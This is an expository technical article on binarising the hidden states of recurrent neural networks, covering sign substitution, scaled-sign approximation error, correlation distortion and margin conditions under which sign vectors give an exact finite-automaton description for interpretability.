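# Binary and continuous hidden states in recurrent neural networks, and what taking signs does to interpretability

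## Recurrent networks, hidden states and three ways to make them binary

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory from each item to the next. This memory, the hidden state $h$, is a vector of real numbers, each of which is the activation (the output) of one unit. The network combines each new item with the old hidden state to compute a new one, and computes its prediction from that. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) lists language modelling, speech recognition, handwriting and machine translation among the uses of such networks. The transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, came two years later.

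Researchers have tried to read the hidden state since at least 1991. That year, Jeffrey Elman followed the path of a small network's hidden state as it processed the words of a sentence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites his study and work from the 1990s that turned recurrent networks into finite automata. Hidden states are hard to read because their individual numbers rarely mean much. In language experiments, *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017) found that each input word changes almost every unit, and that a single unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words.

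One way to simplify a hidden state is to keep only the signs of its numbers, which turns 300 real numbers into a string of 300 plus and minus ones. How much is lost depends on the network and on how the signs are used. "Binary hidden state" can mean the signs read off a trained network, the state of a trained network that is forced to run on its signs, or the state of a network whose units can only output two values. Results about one of these don't necessarily apply to the others.

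### The Elman update

The simplest recurrent network, which Elman described in 1990, computes its next hidden state $h'$ from the current state $h$ and the input $x$ as

$$h' = \tanh(W h + U x + b).$$

The matrix $W$ holds the strengths of the connections from unit to unit, $U$ holds those from the input, and $b$ is a vector of constants. The sum inside the brackets gives one number per unit, the pre-activation, which tanh squashes into the range between −1 and 1. A linear readout, $y = V h + c$, turns the state into an output. In the character-level language models of Karpathy and colleagues, $y$ holds the unnormalised log probability of each possible next character.

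Suppose a network has two units and takes one number as input at each step. The rows of $W$ are (1, 0) and (1, −2), $U$ = (2, 1), $b$ = (0, −0.5), and the readout adds the two units. The hidden state starts at $h$ = (0, 0), and the input is 1 for two steps.

| Step | Pre-activations | Hidden state | Signs | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0.5) | (0.964, 0.462) | (+1, +1) | 1.426 |
| 2 | (2.964, 0.540) | (0.995, 0.493) | (+1, +1) | 1.488 |

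At the second step, unit 2 receives 0.964 from unit 1, −0.924 from itself and 1 from the input. Subtracting 0.5 from their sum gives 0.540.

Between the two steps, the pre-activation of unit 1 rose by 0.96 and that of unit 2 by only 0.04, yet both outputs rose by 0.031. A tanh unit is saturated when its output stays near plus or minus one. Unit 1 is close to saturation, on the flat part of the curve, where even a large change in input barely changes the output, while unit 2 is on the steep part. There is no agreed cut-off for "near". For gates, which range from 0 to 1, Karpathy and colleagues counted anything below 0.1 or above 0.9 as saturated.

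The signs column holds the sign vector $s$, which has +1 where the hidden state is positive and −1 where it is negative. Because tanh preserves the sign of its input, $s$ also gives the signs of the pre-activations.

Gated networks, mainly the gated recurrent unit (GRU) and the long short-term memory network (LSTM), compute extra numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much old memory to keep and how much new content to write. An LSTM also carries a second memory vector, the cell $c$, alongside $h$. A ReLU network keeps Elman's form but replaces tanh with max(0, z), so its units are never negative and have no upper limit.

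Signs are harder to define for LSTMs and ReLU networks than for tanh networks. An LSTM has two states, $h$ and $c$, so one has to say which the signs come from. ReLU states are never negative, so their signs depend on how zero is treated, which is only a technicality for tanh. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines the sign as +1 above zero and −1 otherwise, which separates active ReLU units from inactive ones. *Quantized Neural Networks* (Hubara, Courbariaux and colleagues, 2016) assigns +1 to zero, which would turn every ReLU state into a string of plus ones. The choice matters in practice because people study small ReLU recurrent networks for interpretability. For example, *AlgZoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters* presents one-layer networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence.

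### Reading, substituting and training

Reading the signs means running the network unchanged, recording $s$ at each step and testing what $s$ predicts. Göring and colleagues did this with feedforward image classifiers, which carry no state over time. They took the signs of the last hidden layer and assigned each test image the most common class among the training images whose sign vectors differed from its own in the fewest places. Across 540 large models, this crude classifier was almost as accurate as the full network, but it did noticeably worse in narrow or shallow networks.

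That result shows that the signs contain the answer, but not that the network uses them. As the same authors put it, "informative does not mean causal". To find out whether the network uses the signs, one has to substitute a different state and see what the network does next.

In the two-unit network, replace the state after step 1, (0.964, 0.462), by its signs, (1, 1), and run step 2 again. The pre-activations are now (3, −0.5). Unit 1 barely notices, because rounding 0.964 up to 1 changes little. Unit 2 flips from +0.493 to −0.462, and the readout falls from 1.488 to 0.533. The cause is the weight of −2 that unit 2 has on itself: its true value of 0.462 was less than half of the 1 that replaced it. So the signs at both steps were a correct record of the original run, and the network still went wrong as soon as it had to run on them. (Substituting at the readout only, while the original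 network keeps its real-valued state, is a gentler test. Here it gives a readout of 2 at the second step and leaves every later state untouched.)

Göring and colleagues also tested their classifiers by flipping a random 20% of the signs in every layer, which reduced accuracy to roughly chance. When they kept the signs but replaced every magnitude with a random number, residual networks (networks with shortcut connections around their layers) still reached 93 to 95% accuracy. Plain feedforward networks lost about 2 percentage points with tanh units, but between 32 and 36 with the other three activation functions they tried. The magnitude result may not carry over to recurrent networks, because the researchers saved the correct signs from an undisturbed run and enforced them at every layer. A recurrent network that runs on its own signs has to produce them itself, and each mistake feeds into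 the next step.

A different approach is to train a network with one-bit hidden units. The sign function replaces tanh, so no real-valued state passes from one step to the next. *PixelRNN* (2023), a recurrent network for image sensors that compute inside the pixel array, has hidden states of plus and minus one. The slope of the sign function is zero almost everywhere, which would stop ordinary gradient training, so the designers used the slope of a steep tanh instead during the backward pass (a form of straight-through estimator).

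Substitution and one-bit training are easy to confuse because the arithmetic can be identical. Feed the signs back at every step of a tanh network and, since tanh preserves sign, the next sign vector is

$$s' = \mathrm{sign}(W s + U x + b),$$

which is exactly the update of a one-bit network. The difference lies in where $W$, $U$ and $b$ came from. In the substituted network, training fitted them to graded states, and nothing in that training rewarded them for coping with a 1 where a 0.462 used to be. In the one-bit network, training fitted them to plus and minus ones. A tanh network that collapses when it runs on its signs therefore tells us little about whether a one-bit network could learn the task. It works the other way round too: a successful one-bit network is weak evidence about what a tanh network does inside, even on the same data.

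### Binary weights are something else

Much of the literature on "binary" or "binarised" networks is about weights, not hidden states. Weight quantisation restricts the values of the entries of $W$ and $U$, while activation quantisation restricts the values of units' outputs. A one-bit hidden state is the extreme case of activation quantisation. For recurrent networks, *Loss-aware Binarization of Deep Networks* (2016) binarises the input-to-hidden and hidden-to-hidden weights, and mentions binarising the inputs and hidden states as a further option.

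A recurrent network can have binary weights without binary hidden states, or binary hidden states without binary weights. A tanh network whose weights are all plus or minus one still has a real-valued hidden state, because tanh of a sum of fractions is another fraction, and a network with one-bit units can have 32-bit weights. Hubara and colleagues report the precision of weights and activations separately, and their results show that activation precision matters. They trained a recurrent network with 2,048 ReLU units to predict the next character of newspaper text. With 3-bit weights and 3-bit activations, it scored 1.81 bits per character, where lower is better. With 4-bit activations and the same 3-bit weights, it scored 1.11 (a second entry for the same setting gives 1.05, which equals the full-precision score).

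They also found that binarising the weight matrices $W$ and $U$ of recurrent networks made them much less accurate. This doesn't show whether binarising only the hidden state $h$ would have the same effect.

### What interpretability asks of a hidden state

Nearly all of this engineering aimed to save memory and power. Mechanistic interpretability instead studies how a network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) describe the field's goal as extracting algorithms that humans can understand. A description of a hidden state should therefore be understandable to a person and predict what the network will do, including on inputs not used to build the description.

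Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the network give the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the explanation's intermediate steps also match the network's. In a recurrent network, these steps are the successive hidden states. A rule over signs could therefore get every output right but still misdescribe the mechanism, if it moves through a different sequence of sign vectors from the network's. Méloux and colleagues ask whether the usual criteria identify only one explanation for a given behaviour. They allow that some researchers may not need a unique explanation, as long as the one they have predicts well or lets them control the network.

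A state of $n$ bits looks attractive on all these counts because it turns the network into a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states and a fixed table that gives the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol. The course notes *Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) give the standard definition, which also includes a starting state and a set of accepting states. Their example is parity, the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. The machine needs only two states, "even" and "odd". A 1 switches it to the other state, a 0 leaves it where it is, and it accepts if it ends in "odd". Anyone can check from these rules that the machine is correct for strings of every length, which testing on examples could not establish.

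With $n$ two-valued units there are at most $2^n$ possible hidden states, plus perhaps a special starting state, so in principle one can list them all in a table. One could also write each unit as a logical formula over the bits of the previous state and the input, then simplify the formulas. *Sparse trinary weighted RNNs as a path to better language model interpretability*, a forum post, proposes a similar approach for language models, which is to make the weights three-valued and mostly zero, replace the activations with Boolean logic, and remove whatever logic simplification shows to be redundant.

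*Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) shows that a finite automaton can represent any recurrent network running at fixed precision, even if its hidden states aren't binary. For a network with $D$ units of $k$ bits each, the automaton has $2^{kD}$ states. Single bits only reduce the number of states. Two units at 32 bits give about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ states, while two one-bit units give four. The number still quickly becomes unmanageable as units are added, and a one-bit version of the 2,048-unit network above would have $2^{2048}$ possible states, too many for anyone to read in a table.

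Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that explanations compress, but so does a zip file, which isn't obviously easier to understand than the original. For large networks, the appeal of binary states has to rest on more than compression, either that the network visits only a few of its possible states or that single bits mean something. Karpathy and colleagues found memory cells in their LSTMs that bear on the second possibility. One switched on inside quotation marks, which a single bit can record. Another tracked the length of the line, starting high and falling slowly with each character until the next newline, so its sign could mark at most one point along the line.

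## What the sign function keeps and what it discards

Replacing a hidden state by its signs throws away every magnitude. To measure the loss, allow the sign vector $s$ one real number, a scale $a$, and look for the $a s$ that comes closest to the hidden state $h$. With $n$ units, the squared distance between them is

$$|h - a s|^2 = |h|^2 - 2a\,(h \cdot s) + n a^2.$$

The last term is simple because every entry of $s$ squares to 1. For positive $a$, the choice of signs affects only $h \cdot s$, which is largest when each entry of $s$ has the same sign as the matching entry of $h$. It then equals the sum of the magnitudes, and setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

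$$a = \frac{1}{n} \sum_i |h_i|,$$

the mean magnitude. Rastegari, Ordonez and colleagues (2016), in *XNOR-Net*, derived this to compress the weights of image classifiers. Pouransari, Tu and Tuzel (2020), in *Least squares binary quantization of neural networks*, proved it for numbers from any distribution.

The signs and the scale leave out the residual, $r = h - a s$. Its dot product with $s$ is $h \cdot s - n a = 0$, so $r$ and $s$ are at right angles, and by Pythagoras $|h|^2 = n a^2 + |r|^2$. The signs and the scale therefore keep a share $n a^2 / |h|^2$ of the squared length, and the square root of that share is the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $s$.

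Take a state of four units.

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $h$ | 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.1 | −0.95 |
| $s$ | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| $a s$ | 0.6875 | −0.6875 | 0.6875 | −0.6875 |
| $r$ | 0.2125 | −0.1125 | −0.5875 | −0.2625 |

The squared length of $h$ is 2.3625, and the scaled signs keep $4 \times 0.6875^2 = 1.8906$ of it, or about 80%. The cosine between $h$ and its sign vector is about 0.89. Most of the error comes from unit 3, which accounts for 0.4% of the squared length of $h$ but 73% of the squared length of $r$, because all four units share one scale and 0.1 becomes 0.69.

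### Equal magnitudes keep the most

Dividing the top and bottom of the retained share by $n$ gives

$$\frac{(\text{mean of } |h_i|)^2}{\text{mean of } h_i^2} = \frac{1}{1 + (\sigma/a)^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the magnitudes. Only their relative spread matters. A state whose entries are all plus or minus 0.01 loses nothing, while a state with a single active unit retains $1/n$.

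| Entries of the state | Mean magnitude | Mean square | Share retained | Angle to signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 0.798 | 1 | 64% ($2/\pi$) | 37° |
| Uniform between −1 and 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | 75% | 30° |
| Magnitudes uniform between 0.9 and 1 | 0.95 | 0.903 | 99.9% | 1.7° |

For a tanh network, the share therefore depends mostly on saturation, which gives all the units a magnitude near 1. They could in principle all settle at 0.3 instead, but it's hard to see what would make hundreds of them do so. If a fraction $p$ of the units sit at plus or minus one and the rest at zero, the mean magnitude and the mean square are both $p$, so the share is also $p$. If ten units in a hundred are unsaturated, taking signs therefore loses at most 10% of the squared length.

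Taking signs can discard more information in other architectures. An LSTM computes $h$ by multiplying the tanh of its cell by an output gate between 0 and 1, so the magnitudes in $h$ can vary even when the cell is saturated. ReLU units do worse if zero is mapped to −1. If the pre-activations are Gaussian around zero, half the units output zero, and a scaled sign vector captures only $1/\pi$, or 32%, of the squared norm of $h$. Using a code of zeros and ones would bring that share back to 64%.

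### Why 37 degrees counts as small

*The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks* (Anderson and Berg, 2017) starts from the Gaussian row of the table to explain why networks with one-bit weights and activations work at all. It shows that the expected cosine between a random Gaussian vector and its sign vector tends to $\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.798$, an angle of about 37°, as the number of dimensions $n$ grows. The scatter around that value shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so with hundreds of units nearly every such vector lies close to 37° from its sign vector.

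An angle of 37° is small in high dimensions, where almost all pairs of random vectors are nearly perpendicular. Their cosine averages zero, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. For 300 units that is 0.058, so a cosine of 0.798 is almost 14 standard deviations above average. In the plane, 37° would be unremarkable, since two random directions are as likely to be 37° apart as 90°. The angle between a vector and its signs grows with dimension, from an average of 22.5° in the plane, but unrelated vectors become much less likely to be within 37° of each other.

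The signs are enough to distinguish a state from unrelated ones, but they approximate it only roughly. With an angle of 37° between the state and its sign vector, the residual is 60% as long as the state.

Anderson and Berg tested the idea on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, by training a convolutional network with one-bit weights and activations. The training method keeps a real-valued weight for each binary one to accumulate small updates, so they could compare both versions of every weight vector. The angles between the two versions were close to the prediction, though slightly larger in the higher layers, and their spread shrank as the dimension increased, as expected.

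They then compared dot products, which the network computes with. Binary and real-valued weights gave highly correlated dot products with the activations, and very few changed sign, except in the first layer. Binarising the activations also barely changed their dot products with the binary weights. This second comparison is closer to taking signs of a hidden state.

The agreement between the binary and real-valued weights depends on the data as well as on the 37° angle. Anderson and Berg shuffled the activations to destroy the relations between units while preserving the distribution of their values, and the correlations in the higher layers dropped substantially. The two sets of weights evidently agree best along the directions that the data occupy. In the final test, restoring the real-valued weights in all the convolutional layers reduced classification performance by only 3 percent, and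 the first layer accounted for the whole loss. Restoring the real-valued activations reduced performance much more, but it also removed the network's main non-linearity, so it isn't a fair test of whether magnitudes matter.

These results are only weak evidence about a trained tanh network, because Anderson and Berg's network was trained with binary activations and had no recurrence. They suggested studying recurrent networks in later work, and so did the conference version of *The High-Dimensional Geometry of Binary Neural Networks*, which added results on three-valued weights and activations.

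### What happens to dot products

Suppose one compares two hidden states by their signs alone. If each pair of matching entries comes from two zero-mean Gaussians with correlation $\rho$, the expected product of their signs is

$$E[s_i s'_i] = \frac{2}{\pi} \arcsin \rho.$$

This is the arcsine law, which *Covariance estimation under one-bit quantization* (2021) also calls Grothendieck's identity. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 1/3.

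The formula has a geometric explanation. Projecting a random Gaussian vector onto two fixed directions separated by an angle $\theta$ gives two numbers with correlation $\rho = \cos \theta$. Their signs differ when the plane perpendicular to the random vector passes between the directions, which happens with probability $\theta/\pi$. For $\rho = 0.5$ the angle is 60°, so the signs agree two thirds of the time and disagree one third of the time, and their correlation is the difference, 1/3.

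The law preserves the order of correlations, with 0.1 becoming 0.06, 0.5 becoming 0.33 and 0.9 becoming 0.71. Similar states therefore tend to have similar sign vectors, which fits the success of Göring and colleagues' sign-matching classifier. *Optimal Correlation Estimators for Quantized Signals* (2012) describes the standard way to undo the distortion, which is to compute $\sin(\pi r_2/2)$ from the measured sign correlation $r_2$. Oddly, when the true correlation is close to plus or minus one, this corrected one-bit estimate is less noisy than the ordinary estimate from the continuous values.

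The formula assumes that the two variables are jointly Gaussian, though according to *Compressed and quantized correlation estimators* (2015), it should hold approximately for some non-Gaussian compressed signals if they are long enough. Saturated tanh units are far from Gaussian, so the exact figures don't apply to them. The same paper also notes that one-bit estimates are insensitive to a signal's power. For hidden states, this means that $h$ and $h/10$ have identical signs.

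Inside a recurrent network the situation is a little different, because usually only the state loses its magnitudes while the weights keep theirs. If a weight vector $w$ varies in proportion to $h$, apart from unrelated noise, then

$$w \cdot (a s) \approx \frac{n a^2}{|h|^2}\,(w \cdot h).$$

The average dot product shrinks to exactly the retained share of its original value, 0.64 in the Gaussian case. Zandieh, Daliri and colleagues (2025), in *TurboQuant*, a method for compressing vectors, make the general point that codes chosen to minimize squared error give biased dot products. A larger scale, 0.859 instead of 0.6875 for the four-unit state, removes the bias but increases the error.

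Anderson and Berg could ignore this factor because their network normalises its dot products, which cancels any constant multiplier. A plain Elman network doesn't normalise them, so if the recurrent term $W h$ shrinks while the input term $U x + b$ stays the same, the balance shifts from memory towards input.

### Signs depend on the choice of axes

Unlike its length, the signs of a hidden state depend on the axes used to describe it. Rotating the four-unit state by 10° in the plane of units 1 and 3 changes those two entries from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.904, −0.058). The third unit's sign flips even though the rotation loses no information, and a readout could compensate exactly by rotating its own weights. The retained share changes as well. The state (1, 1) matches its signs perfectly, but rotating it by 45° gives (1.414, 0), and the share drops to one half.

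Anderson and Berg attribute the first layer's odd behaviour to its input, a patch of 3 × 3 pixels in three colours, or 27 numbers. Three directions account for 90% of the variance in these numbers, and the top two are uniform colours across the whole patch. The data therefore lie in a thin slice of the space, tilted in a particular way relative to the pixel axes, whereas the theory assumes a random orientation. Shuffling the pixels raised the correlation in this layer. A recurrent state that moves along only a few directions could have the same problem.

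They proposed rotating a vector before taking signs and rotating it back afterwards:

$$h \mapsto R^T\,\mathrm{sign}(R h),$$

where $R$ is a rotation matrix. With $R$ equal to the identity, this is the ordinary sign function. They thought it might help with LSTMs, whose forget gates multiply the cell entry by entry and so single out a particular set of axes, but they left that untested.

Tanh also singles out the unit axes, because it acts on each unit separately and each unit saturates separately. This is a good reason to take signs along those axes, but it doesn't guarantee that the axes mean anything. Suppose a two-unit network starts from (0.5, −0.3) and stores a yes/no fact by adding 0.2 to both units for "yes" and subtracting 0.2 from both for "no". The two states are (0.7, −0.1) and (0.3, −0.5), which both have the signs (+1, −1), so the signs don't distinguish "yes" from "no". The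 sum of the two units is 0.6 for "yes" and −0.2 for "no", so a 45° rotation would put the fact into the sign of a single coordinate. Signs are a good description only if the network stores its distinctions along the unit axes, or if someone has found a rotation that aligns them.

Engineers use random rotations for a different purpose, to compress vectors. *DRIVE* (2021), a method for sending vectors between computers, rotates a vector at random and transmits the signs and one scale, and the receiver then reverses the rotation. TurboQuant also begins with a random rotation, though *Pairwise-Independent Dithering for Single-Stage Hadamard Quantization* (2026) points out that the general recipe is older. In high dimensions, a random rotation makes the entries of any vector look roughly Gaussian. Zandieh and colleagues therefore report a one-bit error of about 36% of the squared length, the remainder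 after the 64% above, even for the worst possible vector.

Randomly rotating the state before taking signs would usually be a bad choice for interpretability. If taking signs along a saturated state's own axes keeps 99.9% of its squared length, doing so after a random rotation would keep only about 64%. Each new bit would also mix all the original units, making it harder to say what any one bit records.

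### More bits from the residual

If one sign per unit is too crude, one can binarise the residual $r$ too, by scaling its signs by its mean magnitude. Subtracting the result from $r$ leaves a new residual, and the step can be repeated as often as needed. In the four-unit example, the residual has signs (+1, −1, −1, −1) and a mean magnitude of 0.294. Adding this second layer lowers unit 3 from 0.69 to 0.39 and raises the magnitudes of the other three to 0.98. The retained share rises from 80% to about 95%.

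This greedy method isn't optimal, because it never goes back to adjust the first scale. Pouransari and colleagues solved the two-bit case exactly. For the four-unit state, the best scales are 0.492 and 0.392, which allow magnitudes of 0.883 and 0.1, and the share rises to 99.5%. The second bit is now easy to interpret, because it matches the first when the unit is strongly active and differs when the unit is weakly active. In the later layers of a trained image classifier, their optimal two-bit code approximated the activations better than the greedy four-bit code, measured by the angle to the original vector.

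*Alternating Multi-bit Quantization for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2018) applies repeated binarisation to LSTM and GRU language models. The method starts from the greedy solution, then alternates between improving the scales and improving the signs. It quantises the hidden state at every step, before multiplying it by the weight matrices. The LSTM's cell isn't part of that multiplication and stays real-valued, so the LSTMs still have a graded memory. The recurrent experiments use at least two bits for the hidden state, so they don't show whether one bit would be enough.

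Extra bits reduce the error quickly. For Gaussian entries, Zandieh and colleagues give errors of 0.117, 0.03 and 0.009 of the squared length at two, three and four bits. But extra bits also enlarge the set of possible states, which makes the network harder to write out as a table.

### Most of the length is not most of the behaviour

A code that keeps 90% of a state may keep much less of what the network does with it. In the two-unit Elman network from the earlier example, the state after the first step is (0.964, 0.462), and its best scaled signs, (0.713, 0.713), retain 89% of it. When the second step uses this approximation, unit 2 receives a pre-activation of −0.213 instead of 0.540, so its sign still flips. Choosing the best scale improves the readout from 0.533 to 0.781, but the correct value is 1.488.

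Splitting the recurrent input to unit 2 shows why. Its weights are $w$ = (1, −2), and

$$w \cdot h = a\,(w \cdot s) + w \cdot r = -0.713 + 0.753 = 0.040.$$

The residual holds only 11% of the squared length, but it contributes slightly more to this sum than the signs do, and with the opposite sign. A component's contribution depends on its alignment with the weights as well as its length, and this $w$ happens to point mostly along $r$.

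Taking signs can preserve nearly all of a hidden state's squared length and still lose the information that determines the output. For example, a network might have 100 units, of which 99 stay at 1 while the last rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as a line of text gets longer, and a readout that uses only the last unit. The signs are all +1 at every step. They retain over 99% of the squared length because the 99 constant units supply almost all of it, but they lose the change in the last unit, the only one that affects the output.

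The share of squared length kept can also understate how much useful information the signs preserve. The state (0.1, −0.9) keeps only 61% of its squared length, but its signs are enough for a readout that only checks whether unit 2 is negative. Anderson and Berg cite a 2014 finding by Agrawal and colleagues that binarising the features in the higher layers of an image classifier barely changed its performance. The effect of discarding the residual depends on whether the network's weights use it, which has to be measured in each network.

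Experiments on weights also show that a smaller error does not always mean better predictions. Xu and colleagues quantised the weights of trained language models without retraining and recorded both the squared error and the perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. They concluded that smaller errors went with lower perplexity, and their results mostly support this. In the GRU, however, a greedy four-bit code with a relative error of 0.304 had a perplexity of 99.2, while a refined two-bit code with a relative error of 0.128 had a perplexity of 111.6.

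Pouransari and colleagues found a starker case when they replaced the trained weights of ResNet-18, an image classifier, with scaled signs. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 69.6% at full precision to 0.1%, which is chance for a thousand classes. A version they trained with one-bit weights and activations reached 58.9%, so one-bit precision alone doesn't explain the drop to 0.1%.

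## When the signs are an adequate description of the network

Whether the signs describe a network well depends on what the network does next, and one can define this by comparing pairs of states. Call a hidden state reachable if the network arrives at it from its starting state on some sequence of inputs. The signs are an exact description of the network if any two reachable states with equal signs have equal signs at the next step, whatever the next input, and give equal outputs. With $F(h, x)$ for the next hidden state and $G(h)$ for the output, the condition is

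$$\mathrm{sign}(h_1) = \mathrm{sign}(h_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \mathrm{sign}\,F(h_1, x) = \mathrm{sign}\,F(h_2, x) \text{ for every } x, \text{ and } G(h_1) = G(h_2).$$

The condition covers only one step, but it also applies to every later step, because the two states have equal signs again after each one. If the inputs come from a finite alphabet, one can then discard the magnitudes and write the network as a finite automaton whose states are sign vectors. For most purposes, "equal outputs" should mean equal decisions, such as accept or reject, or the same most likely next character, because a linear readout of a graded state almost never gives the same number twice.

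Carrasco, Forcada and colleagues (2000), in *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines in Discrete-Time Recurrent Neural Nets*, set similar conditions for a network to behave like a finite-state machine. They assign each machine state its own region of hidden-state space. From every point in a region, each input symbol must lead into the correct next region and produce the correct output. An exact sign description uses the regions defined by the signs, but its conditions are weaker because they apply only to states the network can reach. With a finite alphabet, as Carrasco and colleagues note, the network visits only a countable set of points, so it can behave exactly like the machine even if the conditions fail at a point it never visits.

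The two-unit Elman network from the earlier examples doesn't have an exact sign description. If its input is 1 at every step, both units stay positive for twelve steps, and unit 2 turns negative at the thirteenth. The signs and the input don't change before then, but the magnitude of unit 2 swings more and more widely. It goes from 0.05 at step 11 to 0.88 at step 12, which is large enough for the unit's weight of −2 on itself to push it below zero at the next step.

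### Measuring how far a network falls short

When the description isn't exact, one can measure how often it fails by using recorded runs to build a table of the sign vector that usually follows each combination of sign vector and input. The sign mismatch rate is the share of steps in fresh runs where this table gives the wrong next sign vector. It matters whether the rate is per unit or per vector. If each of 300 units is wrong 0.1% of the time, independently, then 26% of the sign vectors contain a mistake. Small rates also add up over time. At 1% per step, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is 63%.

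The other measure is added prediction loss, which is how much worse predictions get when they are made from the signs. For language models it is usually measured in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. A sign mismatch adds no loss if nothing downstream uses that hidden unit, but a single mismatch in a memory unit can spoil every later prediction.

The measures can disagree badly, as they do for the two-unit network. From step 12 onwards, unit 2 is negative at odd steps and positive at even ones, so a table that switches between (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) is right every time. But a copy of the network that runs on its own signs from the start begins alternating immediately, with unit 2 negative at even steps. From step 13 onwards, the copy follows the table but has the wrong sign for unit 2 at every step.

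Michalenko, Shah and colleagues (2019) drew a related distinction in *Representing Formal Languages*. They trained networks on about 500 regular languages (sets of strings that a finite automaton can recognise) and compared each network with the smallest automaton for its language, using decoders that map hidden states to automaton states. Decoding accuracy is how often the decoder names the correct automaton state. Transitional accuracy is how often decoding the network's next state gives the same answer as decoding its current state and then moving the automaton one step. A decoder can have high decoding accuracy without preserving the transitions.

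Both measures also depend on the length of the test sequences. *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Omlin and Giles, 1996) describes how networks trained to imitate automata get worse on long strings as their internal states drift. So a low mismatch rate on sequences of the training length doesn't guarantee a low rate on sequences ten times longer.

### A margin that guarantees an exact description

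For saturated tanh units, there is a way to prove that the signs are enough without comparing every pair of states. Suppose each unit lies within $e$ of plus or minus one. Let $z_i$ be the pre-activation that unit $i$ receives from the real state, and $\hat z_i$ the one it would receive from the signs:

$$z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} h_j + (Ux + b)_i, \qquad \hat z_i = \sum_j W_{ij} s_j + (Ux + b)_i.$$

Each $h_j$ differs from $s_j$ by at most $e$, so the two pre-activations differ by at most $e$ times the sum of the absolute incoming weights:

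$$|z_i - \hat z_i| \le e \sum_j |W_{ij}|.$$

If $|\hat z_i|$ exceeds this bound, $z_i$ and $\hat z_i$ have the same sign, and the current signs and the input fix the next sign of unit $i$. To repeat the argument at the following step, the new state must also lie within $e$ of plus or minus one, which requires $|z_i| \ge \mathrm{artanh}(1 - e)$. Both requirements hold if

$$|\hat z_i| \;\ge\; e \sum_j |W_{ij}| + \mathrm{artanh}(1 - e).$$

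A search can check a network that has a finite set of inputs. It starts from the sign vectors the network can have after one step, follows them under every input, and tests every unit at each new sign vector. If the search runs out of new vectors without a failure, the real network follows the sign table forever. The first step needs a separate check because most networks start from a state of zeros, which isn't near plus or minus one. The readout also needs a check. If the decision is the sign of $V s + c$, then $|V s + c|$ has to exceed $e$ times the sum of the absolute readout weights.

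The single unit $h' = \tanh(4h + x)$, where $x$ can be −8, 0 or 8, is a latch, or one-bit memory. An input of 8 sets it to plus one, −8 sets it to minus one, and 0 leaves it unchanged. The pre-activations computed from signs are as follows.

| Sign now | $x = -8$ | $x = 0$ | $x = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −4 | 4 | 12 |
| −1 | −12 | −4 | 4 |

For $e = 0.05$, the threshold is $0.05 \times 4 + \mathrm{artanh}(0.95) = 0.2 + 1.832 = 2.032$. The smallest entry in the table has size 4, so the latch easily meets the condition. With no input, a latch at 0.95 moves to $\tanh(3.8) = 0.999$, so small errors shrink. A latch that starts at exactly zero stays there until the first write, so the guarantee begins with that write. The latch fails the condition for the stricter $e = 0.0005$, because when it holds its value it settles at about 0.9993, which is more than 0.0005 below one.

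If the weight is changed to 0.9 and the inputs are graded, the unit $h' = \tanh(0.9h + x)$ is a leaky integrator, which keeps a slowly fading total of its inputs. The states 0.9 and 0.1 are both reachable and both positive. After an input of −0.5, the first has a pre-activation of $0.81 - 0.5 = 0.31$ and moves to 0.30, while the second has $0.09 - 0.5 = -0.41$ and moves to −0.39. The two states start with the same sign but have different signs after the same input, so the signs can't be an exact description. No choice of $e$ satisfies the margin condition either, because with zero input it would require $0.9(1 - e) \ge \mathrm{artanh}(1 - e)$, and artanh of a positive number is always larger than the number itself.

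A network can fail the margin condition and still have an exact sign description. The condition covers the worst case, in which every unit is off by the full $e$ and all the errors shift the sum in the same direction. With 300 Gaussian incoming weights of average size 0.1 and $e = 0.05$, the worst-case total error is 1.5. If the units' errors are spread evenly between 0 and 0.05 in size, with random signs and no relation to the weights, the typical total error is only about 0.06. Carrasco and colleagues make the same point about their own conditions for logistic units, whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. They split that range into low, high and forbidden intervals, as designers of digital circuits do with voltages, and required even the worst point of each region to give the correct result, though the network may never reach that point.

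The condition explains why large weights make a network more discrete. Multiplying all the weights and biases by a constant scales $|\hat z_i|$ and the error bound equally but leaves $\mathrm{artanh}(1 - e)$ unchanged. If the pre-activations exceed the error bound, a large enough multiplier therefore satisfies the condition. Omlin and Giles saw this effect in a network of 101 logistic units that they programmed by hand to imitate a random 100-state automaton. They varied the strength $H$ of the programmed weights and tested 1,000 strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network made many mistakes when $H$ was small, improved sharply between 5 and 6, and made none above 6.3.

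Training can produce this kind of network too. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained 20-unit tanh networks with added noise and found a few active units with values close to plus or minus one. When they started a network from many points in one cluster of states and presented one symbol, all the points moved to the same next cluster. After they disturbed the starting states with Gaussian noise, the network returned to the expected clusters within a few steps. Rounding the active units to their signs would usually disturb the states much less than this noise did.

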